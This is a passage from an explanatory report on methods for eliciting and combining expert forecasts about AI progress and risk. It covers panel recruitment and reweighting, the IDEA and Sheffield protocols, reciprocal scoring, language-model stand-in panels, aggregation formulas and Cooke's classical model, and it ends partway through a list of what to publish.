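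People who know a subject well can also misjudge how much they know about it. People's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked computing professionals, and students at a Californian university, about both the computing industry and the university. Each group was about as overconfident on its own subject as on the other's. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the true value but were also narrower, so they contained it about as often as the non-experts' intervals did.

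Credentials are a poor way to find the best forecasters. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people made forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish on one reef and the water temperature. Thirteen of the questions later had answers. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy, and colleagues had not recommended the most accurate participants. The only clear difference was between men and women. Men's 80% intervals contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women's, though participants had recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts.

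That study suggests that once people know enough to understand a question, further credentials add little. It does not show that knowledge is useless, because nearly everyone in it worked in or near the field. A record of past forecasts is a better guide than credentials to who will forecast well. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that psychological measures help predict accuracy when there is little record, but that past performance becomes the stronger predictor as results come in. An organiser could therefore start with a few questions that resolve within months, such as whether a model will pass one of the seven smaller tests this year.

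### How the monthly panel found its experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also surveys 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, whose forecasting records come from geopolitical tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

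Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they drew up a list for each group. The computer scientists were highly cited authors and writers of top-rated conference papers. The economists included people who had written about AI or spoken about it at conferences. The industry list came from contributors to leading models and staff at well-funded companies, and the policy list came from think tanks. The team also asked invitees to suggest two more people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, because people tend to recommend those who think as they do.

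The four lists eventually held about 4,000 names, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one survey. For industry, 57 of 1,640 (3.5%) did. By contrast, the organisers invited 67 superforecasters and ended up with 60.

When so few people reply, those who do may differ from those who don't. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents, but only 14% of those invited, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited.

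The remedy is reweighting, which counts some people's answers for more than others'. Suppose that respondents with ties to effective altruism give an event 60% on average and everyone else gives it 30%. The plain average is

$$0.28 \times 60\% + 0.72 \times 30\% = 38.4\%,$$

but with the shares among those invited it is

$$0.14 \times 60\% + 0.86 \times 30\% = 34.2\%.$$

The panel's organisers used raking, which adjusts the weights to match the original list on one characteristic at a time, such as age, education or employer, and repeats the cycle until all the characteristics roughly match. Raking made no meaningful difference to the main results.

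That is reassuring about the panel's early questions, which concerned general progress and adoption. It is less reassuring about questions on catastrophe, where people with ties to effective altruism could well differ more from their colleagues. The organisers also counted anyone who works mainly on AI safety as having such ties, so reweighting reduces the influence of some of the people who have studied dangerous abilities most closely. An organiser who asks about such an ability should publish the results with and without the weights. Reweighting also can't correct for anything the organisers didn't measure. If the company staff who expect rapid progress are too busy to answer surveys, giving extra weight to their less busy colleagues won't make up for the missing answers.

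Several panellists skip questions because they have inside information, so the panel loses answers from some of its best-informed members. This is a serious loss when the question is about a dangerous ability, because the first people to see that ability will probably be testing an unreleased model.

### Payment, reasons and repeated questions

Experts on the panel receive $2,000 a year for twelve surveys of five or six questions, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 a survey. If every expert answered every survey, their fees alone would total about $678,000 a year. The organisers also award prizes for accurate forecasts, scored with proper scoring rules, and for good written explanations of them. People and language models judge the explanations by criteria that the organisers keep secret, so that nobody can write to please the judges.

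The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. Superforecasters also give longer reasons, with 23% running to more than 200 words, compared with 8% of the experts'. The organisers use the reasons to understand disagreements and find badly worded questions. They dropped one question, about AI in school lessons, because panellists had read it in opposite ways.

Keeping the same panel members makes it possible to distinguish a change of opinion from a change in who is answering. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts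 changed more than these averages did, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

### The IDEA protocol, step by step

Members of the monthly panel do not discuss their forecasts before submitting them. A smaller group can do so, and one way to organise the discussion is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends a group of 10 to 20 people of varied age, background and speciality.

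1. *Investigate.* After an opening call that explains the purpose and the definitions, each expert works alone for about two weeks. Experts may use any source and talk to anyone outside the group, but not to each other. They then send in private first answers.
2. *Discuss.* The organiser checks the answers for slips, such as a percentage typed as a fraction, and sends everyone a graph of all the answers under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true figure very high or very low. The aim is to clear up misreadings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree.
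3. *Estimate.* Each expert gives a second private answer.
4. *Aggregate.* The organiser combines the second answers by a formula.

For quantities, the protocol uses a four-step question. On the beginner-team trial, it might read:

> Realistically, what is the lowest number of the 20 AI-directed teams that could succeed?
>
> Realistically, what is the highest number?
>
> What is your best guess?
>
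> How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number will fall between your lowest and highest?

The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Experts choose their own level of confidence, so the organiser has to put their ranges on a common scale before anyone can compare them. If $L$, $B$ and $U$ are the lowest number, best guess and highest number, $C$ is the expert's confidence and $S$ is the common level, usually 80%, the adjusted range runs from

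$$B - (B-L)\frac{S}{C} \quad \text{to} \quad B + (U-B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

An expert who answers 4, 14, 9 and 60% gets a range from $9 - 5 \times \frac{80}{60} \approx 2.3$ to $9 + 5 \times \frac{80}{60} \approx 15.7$. This linear stretching is crude, but the expert sees the result and can change it in the second round.

Letting experts choose the confidence level for their own ranges may make them less overconfident, although asking everyone for an 80% range from the start would be simpler. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested question formats on epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists. Across three studies, 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is better than in most earlier research. In the two studies that compared formats, overconfidence was 0.61 standard deviations lower when experts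 set their own level, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be tiny.

For the probability of a single event, such as at least 12 teams succeeding, experts using IDEA skip the last step and give only a lowest, highest and best probability, because few people can say how confident they are in a range of probabilities.

The monthly panel shows experts a baseline beside each question. In their guide, Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold such figures until the discussion, because experts anchor on them, even when they are irrelevant. The organiser of the beginner-team survey could combine the two approaches by giving experts all the definitions and sample photographs at the start, and the success rates from the Active Site trial between the rounds.

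### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

In the Sheffield method, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, experts also begin with private judgements. They then meet and, with a facilitator's help, settle on one probability distribution for the group. They are asked what a reasonable, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion, so they don't have to pretend to share a belief. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* calls this way of combining judgements behavioural, as opposed to mathematical.

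| | First answers | Contact between experts | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | Private | Written summaries without names, over several rounds | A statistic, such as the median of the last round |
| IDEA | Private | One discussion, with answers under code names | A formula applied to the second private answers |
| Sheffield | Private | A meeting with a facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees on |
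| Monthly panel | Private | None before submitting; members can compare answers once the results are out | Medians or averages for each group |

The Sheffield method suits someone who needs a single input for a risk model, and its meeting makes experts confront each other's reasons. But a confident or senior person can dominate the meeting, and the final distribution doesn't show who disagreed. IDEA is the better choice for a government preparing for a dangerous ability, which should want to know if two of its twelve experts expect that ability next year.

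IDEA is also quicker than Delphi. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). An IDEA study takes two to six weeks once the questions are ready, although writing them can take from two weeks to four months.

### Does discussion improve accuracy?

The reef study offers some evidence because it used IDEA, with participants divided at random into eight groups. After an email discussion, 44 of the 58 people who stayed for the second round changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. The groups' averages improved less. In the median group, when the group's best guess changed, it moved towards the truth only 52% of the time. But the groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time after the discussion, up from 69%. The ranges were no narrower on average, so the discussion had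 not simply made people more confident.

The largest improvement came from correcting a mistake. In one group, all but one person expected at most 0.5 starfish per two-minute survey, and that person's answer raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion the average was 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14. During the study, one participant who had entered 60 explained that they had confused the figure with the percentage of coral cover, and changed the answer to 0.6.

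Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, and people may improve simply by thinking again. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has also helped groups predict which research findings will replicate, but the paper was written by people who developed the protocol. Good results for the whole procedure also do not show that the discussion helps.

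It is easy to get experts to agree. In the SaferAI study of ransomware, the spread of the human experts' answers shrank by about a quarter between rounds, according to Lorenz and Fritz's analysis. There is no true answer to check them against, so we can't tell whether they moved in the right direction. If one expert persuades the others of something false, averaging their answers no longer cancels out their errors.

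Discussion therefore seems useful mainly because it catches misreadings and brings out facts that only one expert knows. To test whether it does more, the organiser could ask a random half of the experts to answer again before they see anyone else's answers. The report should always include the first-round answers, so that readers can see how much of the agreement came after the first round.

The reef study also found that groups of five to nine were as accurate as all 58 people combined. A panel of 339 is useful for comparing economists with computer scientists, or for following opinion over time, but a dozen people can probably give a good estimate for the beginner-team trial.

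### Rewarding honesty when the answer is far away

The organiser can score forecasts of the trial with the Brier score in 2030. But a prize that far off may not motivate somebody much in 2026, so it makes sense to also offer prizes for questions that resolve sooner.

Offering a prize for the best forecast can also encourage experts to exaggerate, even if the scoring rule is proper. Suppose 100 experts all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and one prize goes to whoever has the best Brier score. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of winning. If one expert reports 75% instead, that expert wins whenever the event happens, and so has a 70% chance of the prize. Murphy and colleagues note this danger with large prizes for the top performers. The organiser can avoid it by paying each expert an amount that rises linearly as their own score improves.

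Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. For example, nobody will observe how many epidemics would occur if developers removed one ability from every model. One solution is reciprocal scoring, in which the organiser divides the experts into two panels that cannot communicate and pays each expert according to how closely their forecast matches the other panel's median. If experts expect the other panel to try hard to be accurate, their best strategy is to do the same.

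Ezra Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in 2021 on questions whose answers would become known. People scored this way forecast about as accurately as people scored against the real outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no reward for accuracy. That is encouraging, but on such questions the truth is the obvious answer for two panels to converge on. On the risk of an epidemic in 2031, the obvious answer may be a well-known published figure, such as the 0.3% from the biorisk study, whether or not it is right.

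The main objection is that the method rewards people for guessing the consensus. Suppose a plant scientist knows from unpublished work that beginners nearly always ruin their jars, and so gives the AI-directed teams a 15% chance. If the scientist expects the other panel to say 50%, the expected penalty under squared scoring is $(0.15-0.5)^2 \approx 0.12$ for reporting 15% and zero for reporting 50%. The scientist therefore has a reason to report 50%, and the organiser would then miss information that nobody else had.

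A similar argument arose over the monthly panel's question about how members would vote in 2030. Karger defended asking people to predict their peers' answers. Karger's example was Bob, who will say that AI progress is rapid no matter what happens. If researchers ask Bob what the others will say, his forecast depends less on his own view, and they can score it. titotal replied that a single question cannot separate people's views about AI progress from their views about the panel. One person may answer 50% because AI progress is hard to predict, and another because they expect the panel's members to choose at random. titotal suggested also asking people directly what they believe, without scoring the answer.

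That seems right for reciprocal scoring as well. The plant scientist can then report a belief of 15% and a prediction of 50% for the other panel, and explain the difference. A large gap may mean that someone has evidence the others lack. Sharing evidence with both panels before they answer reduces the problem, because the evidence is then no longer private. The monthly panel has not settled the matter either. None of its first three surveys used such a method, and the institute is running experiments to compare several.

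### Language models as stand-in experts

SaferAI used simulated experts for most of its risk model, and Lorenz and Fritz tested how well this works. They gave five copies of a language model different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy estimated a quantity and gave its reasons. Another copy then summarised the answers without attributing them, and the five revised their estimates.

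Nobody knows the true chance that a criminal succeeds with AI's help, so the researchers first tested a single round on something they could check. They showed the simulated panel AI systems' scores on a hacking benchmark, with one left out, and asked for the missing score. On three benchmarks, panels made from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, errors were much larger, so the panels were relying on what they knew about each system.

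On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the missing system was better than every system the panel had seen. That case matters most here because forecasting an ability that no AI has yet always means going beyond the known range.

The simulated panels also matched human experts best on questions close to known figures. In SaferAI's earlier study of malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. But for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, the models' median was about half the human experts' median. For the contribution by 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

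Five personas run on the same model should not be counted as five experts. In the ransomware study, switching personas changed a first-round estimate by 2.4 points on average, and switching the underlying model changed it by 4.8. After the summary, those differences were 0.5 and 4.4. The personas had come to agree closely with each other, but models from different companies still disagreed almost as much as before. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models.

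Using simulated panels to test the wording of questions already looks safe. In the ransomware study, both simulated panels gave oddly low figures for the cost of a successful attack. Their written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the average ransom by the share of victims who pay, when the question meant the average ransom among victims who do pay. Clearer wording removed most of the gap. An organiser can test a draft question on several models in an afternoon, check their written reasons for misreadings, and fix the wording before any human expert sees it.

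Language models have also become much better at forecasting in general. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares teams of bots and professional forecasters on live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). That tie is between teams, and *AI forecasting in 2026* noted that professionals still led individual bots on Metaculus's leaderboard. Live comparisons are stronger evidence than tests on past questions, where the answer may have leaked into what the model can read. But these questions resolve within months, and forecasting them well does not guarantee accurate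 forecasts about 2029.

Asking an AI model about AI raises two further problems. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, and AI changes more in a year than most subjects do. GPT-5.1's data ends in September 2024, so without a briefing its answers would not reflect that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team of virologists in April 2025. Models are also trained on the published forecasts of AI researchers, so a model that agrees with the experts may be repeating them, and the organiser should not count its answer as independent support.

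A developer may also have trained its model to sound reassuring or alarming about AI's dangers, which could affect the model's probabilities. The developer has an interest in some of the answers, because a forecast that a dangerous ability is close may oblige it to pay for safeguards. Human experts at AI companies have the same conflict of interest. A survey can balance them with people who work elsewhere, but every leading model comes from a company with a stake in the answers.

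For the beginner-team trial, the organiser could give models from several developers the same briefing as the human experts and score them all on the early tests. The report should keep the models' forecasts separate from the experts' forecasts. Between the two rounds, the facilitator can show the experts any reason from a model that none of them had thought of, without the model's probability, and let them judge it.

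## Combining the experts' answers

Five experts asked for the probability of some disaster by the end of 2031 might answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Readers of the report will want one number, but four common formulas for combining these answers give results ranging from 2.4% to 17.6%.

### When answers can be combined

The organiser can combine answers only if they concern the same event, under the same conditions, by the same date. One expert might answer 50% assuming that the beginner-team trial takes place, while another answers 30% allowing for the chance that it is cancelled. These two experts may agree completely, and the average of 40% would describe neither view.

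Experts' forecasts can differ because they interpret the question differently. The monthly panel forecast the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and a quarter gave 30% or less. Part of this gap came from different readings of "substantially assist". Murphy and colleagues found from the experts' written reasons that those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speedup of joint work by people and AI, while those with low forecasts read the phrase more strictly.

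When the organiser finds a mismatch like this, it is best to go back to the expert. The organiser should also calculate each expert's forecast for the whole ability before combining forecasts across experts. If one expert gives two independent parts of an ability 90% each and another gives them 10% each, their forecasts for the whole are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging the experts' answers for each part first and then multiplying gives 25%.

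### Four formulas

Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the experts' probabilities. The mean is their sum divided by $n$, and the median is the middle answer. The other two formulas use odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The geometric mean of the odds is

$$o = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n},$$

and the combined probability is $o/(1+o)$. The five experts' odds are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is 0.0835, which is a probability of 7.7%.

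Extremizing moves a combined forecast further from 50%, usually by multiplying the log-odds (the logarithm of $o$) by a factor $a$ greater than one. With $a = 1.5$, the log-odds go from −2.48 to −3.72, and the probability falls to 2.4%.

| Formula | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.6% | One expert has the right picture, and nobody knows which |
| Median | 5% | The extreme answers may be mistakes |
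| Geometric mean of odds | 7.7% | The experts' evidence largely overlaps, and each read it with some error |
| Extremized by 1.5 | 2.4% | The experts hold partly separate evidence, and 50% is the right starting point |

The mean follows from the rules of probability if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right. For an unlikely event, the mean depends mostly on the highest answer. The expert who said 60% contributes 12 of the 17.6 percentage points. If the lowest answer were 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would only fall to 17.4%.

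The median protects the result from a typing error or a misreading, but it would stay at 5% even if the two highest estimates were both 99%. Medians also may not add up to 100% when experts divide 100% among several scenarios. Murphy and colleagues use means for such questions.

The geometric mean gives more weight to low answers than the mean does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second. Each almost rules out the bed they checked and divides the remaining probability equally between the other two. The mean gives the third bed only 50%, while the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add to 100%, gives it about 95%. The higher figure is clearly better, but only because both experts had looked. In the disaster example, changing the lowest answer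 to 0.01% would cut the geometric mean from 7.7% to 3.2%, and changing it to zero would cut the geometric mean to zero, even if the expert had given that answer little thought.

### What the experts know in common

Organisers extremize because averages give too little weight to separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and two experts each see one flip come up heads. Each should then give the next flip a two-in-three chance of heads. The right combined answer is also two in three if they saw the same flip, but three in four if they saw different flips, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. The experts' answers are the same in both cases, so the organiser can't tell from the numbers alone whether to extremize.

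*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that shared evidence can reverse the adjustment, so that the average should move towards 50% instead of away from it. In one example, two experts each see two results, and one says 75% and the other 50%, for an average of 62.5%. The right answer is 67% if they saw four separate results, but 60% if they had one result in common.

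They also point out that a forecast is extreme only in relation to a starting point. In Phoenix, where it rains on about one day in ten, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. The usual formula assumes a starting point of 50%, where the log-odds are zero. If everyone starts from a known base rate with log-odds $\ell_0$, and the experts' average log-odds are $\bar{\ell}$, the adjusted value should be

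$$\ell_0 + a(\bar{\ell} - \ell_0).$$

If the base rate is 1%, the five experts' 7.7% is a sign that the event is more likely than usual. Extremizing by 1.5 away from that base rate raises the forecast to 19%, instead of lowering it to 2.4%.

The results become absurd if the organiser assumes that the five experts share no evidence. Their evidence should then be added rather than averaged, so the right factor is five. The combined probability is about 1 in 246,000 with a starting point of 50%, and 99.7% with a starting point of 1%.

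Extremizing has nonetheless done well in practice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites a 2014 study in which a factor of two worked well on real forecasts, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, when experts have different amounts of information, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt. But such factors come from large sets of questions with known outcomes, and nobody has such a set for a disaster that has never happened. The experts also disagree about the base rate, and after two weeks of exchanging evidence they share much of it. An organiser who asks about a dangerous ability should therefore probably not extremize the second-round answers.

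The choice of formula matters much less for ordinary events. If five experts say 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, the mean, median and geometric mean all give about 60%, and extremizing by 1.5 gives 65%. For the disaster, the highest result is more than seven times the lowest. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected death toll is 176,000 by one formula and 24,000 by another.

### Combining whole distributions

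When each expert gives several dates or scores, the organiser has a curve for each expert and can average the curves in two ways. Averaging probabilities means taking each year and averaging the experts' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. Averaging quantiles means taking each probability, such as 50%, and averaging the years the experts gave for it.

Averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities give the most different results when experts disagree. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine two experts whose 90% ranges run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. If these are years from now, averaging quantiles gives a range from 5 to 6 years, which both experts thought very unlikely. Averaging probabilities gives a distribution spread between 0 and 11, with most of the probability near the two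 ends. They call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". Averaging quantiles also can't handle an expert who answers "never", because "never" and 2035 have no average.

Even an organiser who wants only a best guess does better to take the median of the experts' combined distribution than to average their medians. In one study that Cooke and colleagues describe, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights.

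### Why averaging calibrated forecasts goes wrong

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging the probabilities of different, well-calibrated forecasters produces an uncalibrated forecast. In the coin example, an expert who has seen one head says two in three, which is right over many such coins. When two experts with separate flips both say two in three, their average is also two in three, but heads then comes up three times in four. When both say one in three, heads comes up one time in four, so the average is too close to one half in both cases.

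The general proof is short. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a calibrated forecast $p_i$, the covariance of $p_i$ and $y$ equals the variance of $p_i$. The covariance of the average $\bar{p}$ with $y$ is therefore the average of the experts' variances. But averaging forecasts that differ cancels some of their movement, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{p}) < \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(p_i) = \operatorname{Cov}(\bar{p}, y).$$

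If $\bar{p}$ were calibrated, the two sides would be equal. Since they are not, outcomes vary more with the average forecast than they should, so the average is not extreme enough.

Combined distributions have an equivalent fault: they are too spread out, and averaging quantiles does not fully avoid this. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three calibrated experts. The variance of the combined distribution should match the actual squared error, which is 2.8 on average. Instead, the variance is 4.2 on average when the probabilities are averaged and 3.5 when the quantiles are averaged.

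Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through an adjustable curve, called a beta transform, fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) reports that this corrected the excess spread for share returns and daily temperatures, but that a curve fitted once corrects only the average fault over the sample, and the fault can change. Forecasters of AI have few past outcomes to fit a curve to, and those they have may come from a period of slower progress.

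The theorem also assumes calibrated experts, but most experts are overconfident, so the extra spread from averaging can be useful. Cooke and colleagues examined 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom would fail a standard test of calibration. Yet when the researchers combined the experts' answers with equal weights and tested the results on held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from perfect calibration. Each test used only a few questions and could have missed moderate miscalibration. Even so, an organiser has little reason to narrow the average when the experts are overconfident.

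### Uncertainty within experts and between them

A wide combined distribution can mean that every expert is unsure or that confident experts disagree. The law of total variance separates the two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid \text{expert})]}_{\text{within experts}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[X \mid \text{expert}])}_{\text{between experts}}.$$

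Suppose one expert expects 6 of the 20 AI-directed teams to succeed and another expects 14, each with a standard deviation of 2. The variance within experts is 4. Each forecast is 4 away from the average of 10, so the variance between experts is 16. The total variance is therefore 20, and 80% of it comes from disagreement between the experts.

On the monthly panel's questions that asked for ranges, 49% of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The split varies by question and by how far ahead the forecast is. For the share of work hours that generative AI assists, the part from experts' own uncertainty fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, while the overall standard deviation grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points. Among members of the public, individuals' own uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variation across questions.

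These shares depend on the curves that Murphy and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers. If the experts are as overconfident as people usually are, each expert's uncertainty should also be larger than reported. The split is still useful because it suggests what to do next. Discussion may reduce disagreement between experts, but if each expert is unsure, only new evidence, such as a trial, will help.

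### Cooke's classical model

All the formulas so far treat the experts equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their field, whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. For each question, experts give three figures, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, about 5% of the true values should fall below a calibrated expert's lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and middle figures, 45% between the middle and highest, and 5% above the highest.

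The calibration score $C$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match those shares at least as badly by chance. The information score $I$ is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$, or zero if $C$ is below a cut-off. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

Suppose that, on ten questions, one expert has 0, 5, 4 and 1 true values in the four intervals, and a colleague has 3, 2, 3 and 2. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives a formula that yields calibration scores of 0.68 for the first expert and 0.014 for the colleague. Even if the colleague's information score is twice as high, the first expert gets 96% of the weight. Narrow ranges do not make up for poor calibration, because calibration scores can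 differ by factors of thousands and information scores rarely do.

In early tests, the model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the researchers judged it by its own formula and on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues later set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the rest, still using the model's own measure of success. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but more precise.

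Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are really better than others or just luckier. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration beat 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone should produce two or three such studies.

It is harder to tell which experts are better. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts' weights varied between zero and 100% depending on which questions the researchers used. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. It also cites some evidence that equal weights do about as well as weights based on test answers, or only slightly worse.

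Calleo adds that an expert's errors on different test questions are often correlated. If eight questions ask about terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, one unexpected global surge can make every expert look badly calibrated. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates vary with the assumptions. In one of these studies, the standard method gave a single expert 98% of the weight, and Calleo's correction reduced this to 85%.

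This is a serious problem for AI, where general progress drives most of the outcomes. Ten questions about next spring's benchmark scores are nearly one question about how fast AI will improve by then. If progress is unusually fast, the method will favor experts who expected fast progress, whether or not their reasons were good. Known answers are also hard to hide from AI researchers, who read new results the day they appear.

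For test questions, Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for measurements that somebody has made but not published. For the beginner-team trial, the organiser could use results from the practice teams, such as how many of 100 jars had mould after two weeks or how many photographs an existing model diagnosed correctly. These questions test whether experts know the limits of their knowledge about beginners and current models, but not whether they can predict what a future model will do. It is therefore safer to use the equally weighted forecast as the main result and report the performance-weighted one beside it if there are enough varied test questions.

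### The case against a single number

A single combined forecast can hide a sharp disagreement between two groups. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the worried group and the sceptics at one point gave existential catastrophe probabilities of about 25% and 0.1%. The mean is 12.6%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.8%. An official who hears only "12.6%" might think the experts are all moderately concerned.

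*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to single probabilities, even from one person, because they don't distinguish randomness from ignorance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 17%. At most four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 67%. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is one in three.

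Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Dividing the first by the sum of the first two gives the probability. An expert who gives 0.25, 0.75 and 0 therefore has the same probability, 25%, as one who gives 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, although the second reports almost total ignorance. The worried group and the sceptics could have equally strong evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it.

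The distinction is useful, but a small change in one expert's answer can change the result a lot. If the second expert changed 0.001 to 0.002, the probability would rise from 25% to 40%. Different rules for combining experts' answers also give different results. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and combines their answers in several ways.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | How the rule treats conflict | Belief | Plausibility |
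|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | There is none | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Removes it and rescales the rest (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Counts it as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's 4.2% matches the result of extremizing by a factor of two from 50%, and both methods assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that nobody knows whether Belief and Plausibility are more accurate than probabilities. The brief recommends only that officials keep asking for the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. An organiser can easily add both questions to a survey.

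### Decisions still need weights

An official who has to make a decision must weigh how likely the possible outcomes are. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a governor deciding whether to evacuate Miami when three equally trusted weather models put the chance of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%. Either choice implies a judgment about whether a hit is likely enough to justify evacuating. Telling the governor that a hit has a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 70% would leave the governor to make that judgment without help.

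But the official may not need a precise number. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent a disaster that costs $10 billion. Judged by average cost alone, it is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is higher than the safeguard's price divided by $10 billion. At a price of $100 million, that threshold is 1%, and all four formulas give a higher probability from the five experts' answers. At $3 billion, the threshold is 30%, and none of them does. At $1 billion, the threshold is 10%, and only the mean is higher. The decision then depends on how much to trust the expert who said 60%, so the official should read that expert's reasons before deciding.

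### What to publish besides the aggregate

The organiser should choose the main formula before seeing any answers, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick from a wide range of results. The report should then include:

- every expert's answers from both rounds, under code names, with the reasons and the exact wording of the question;
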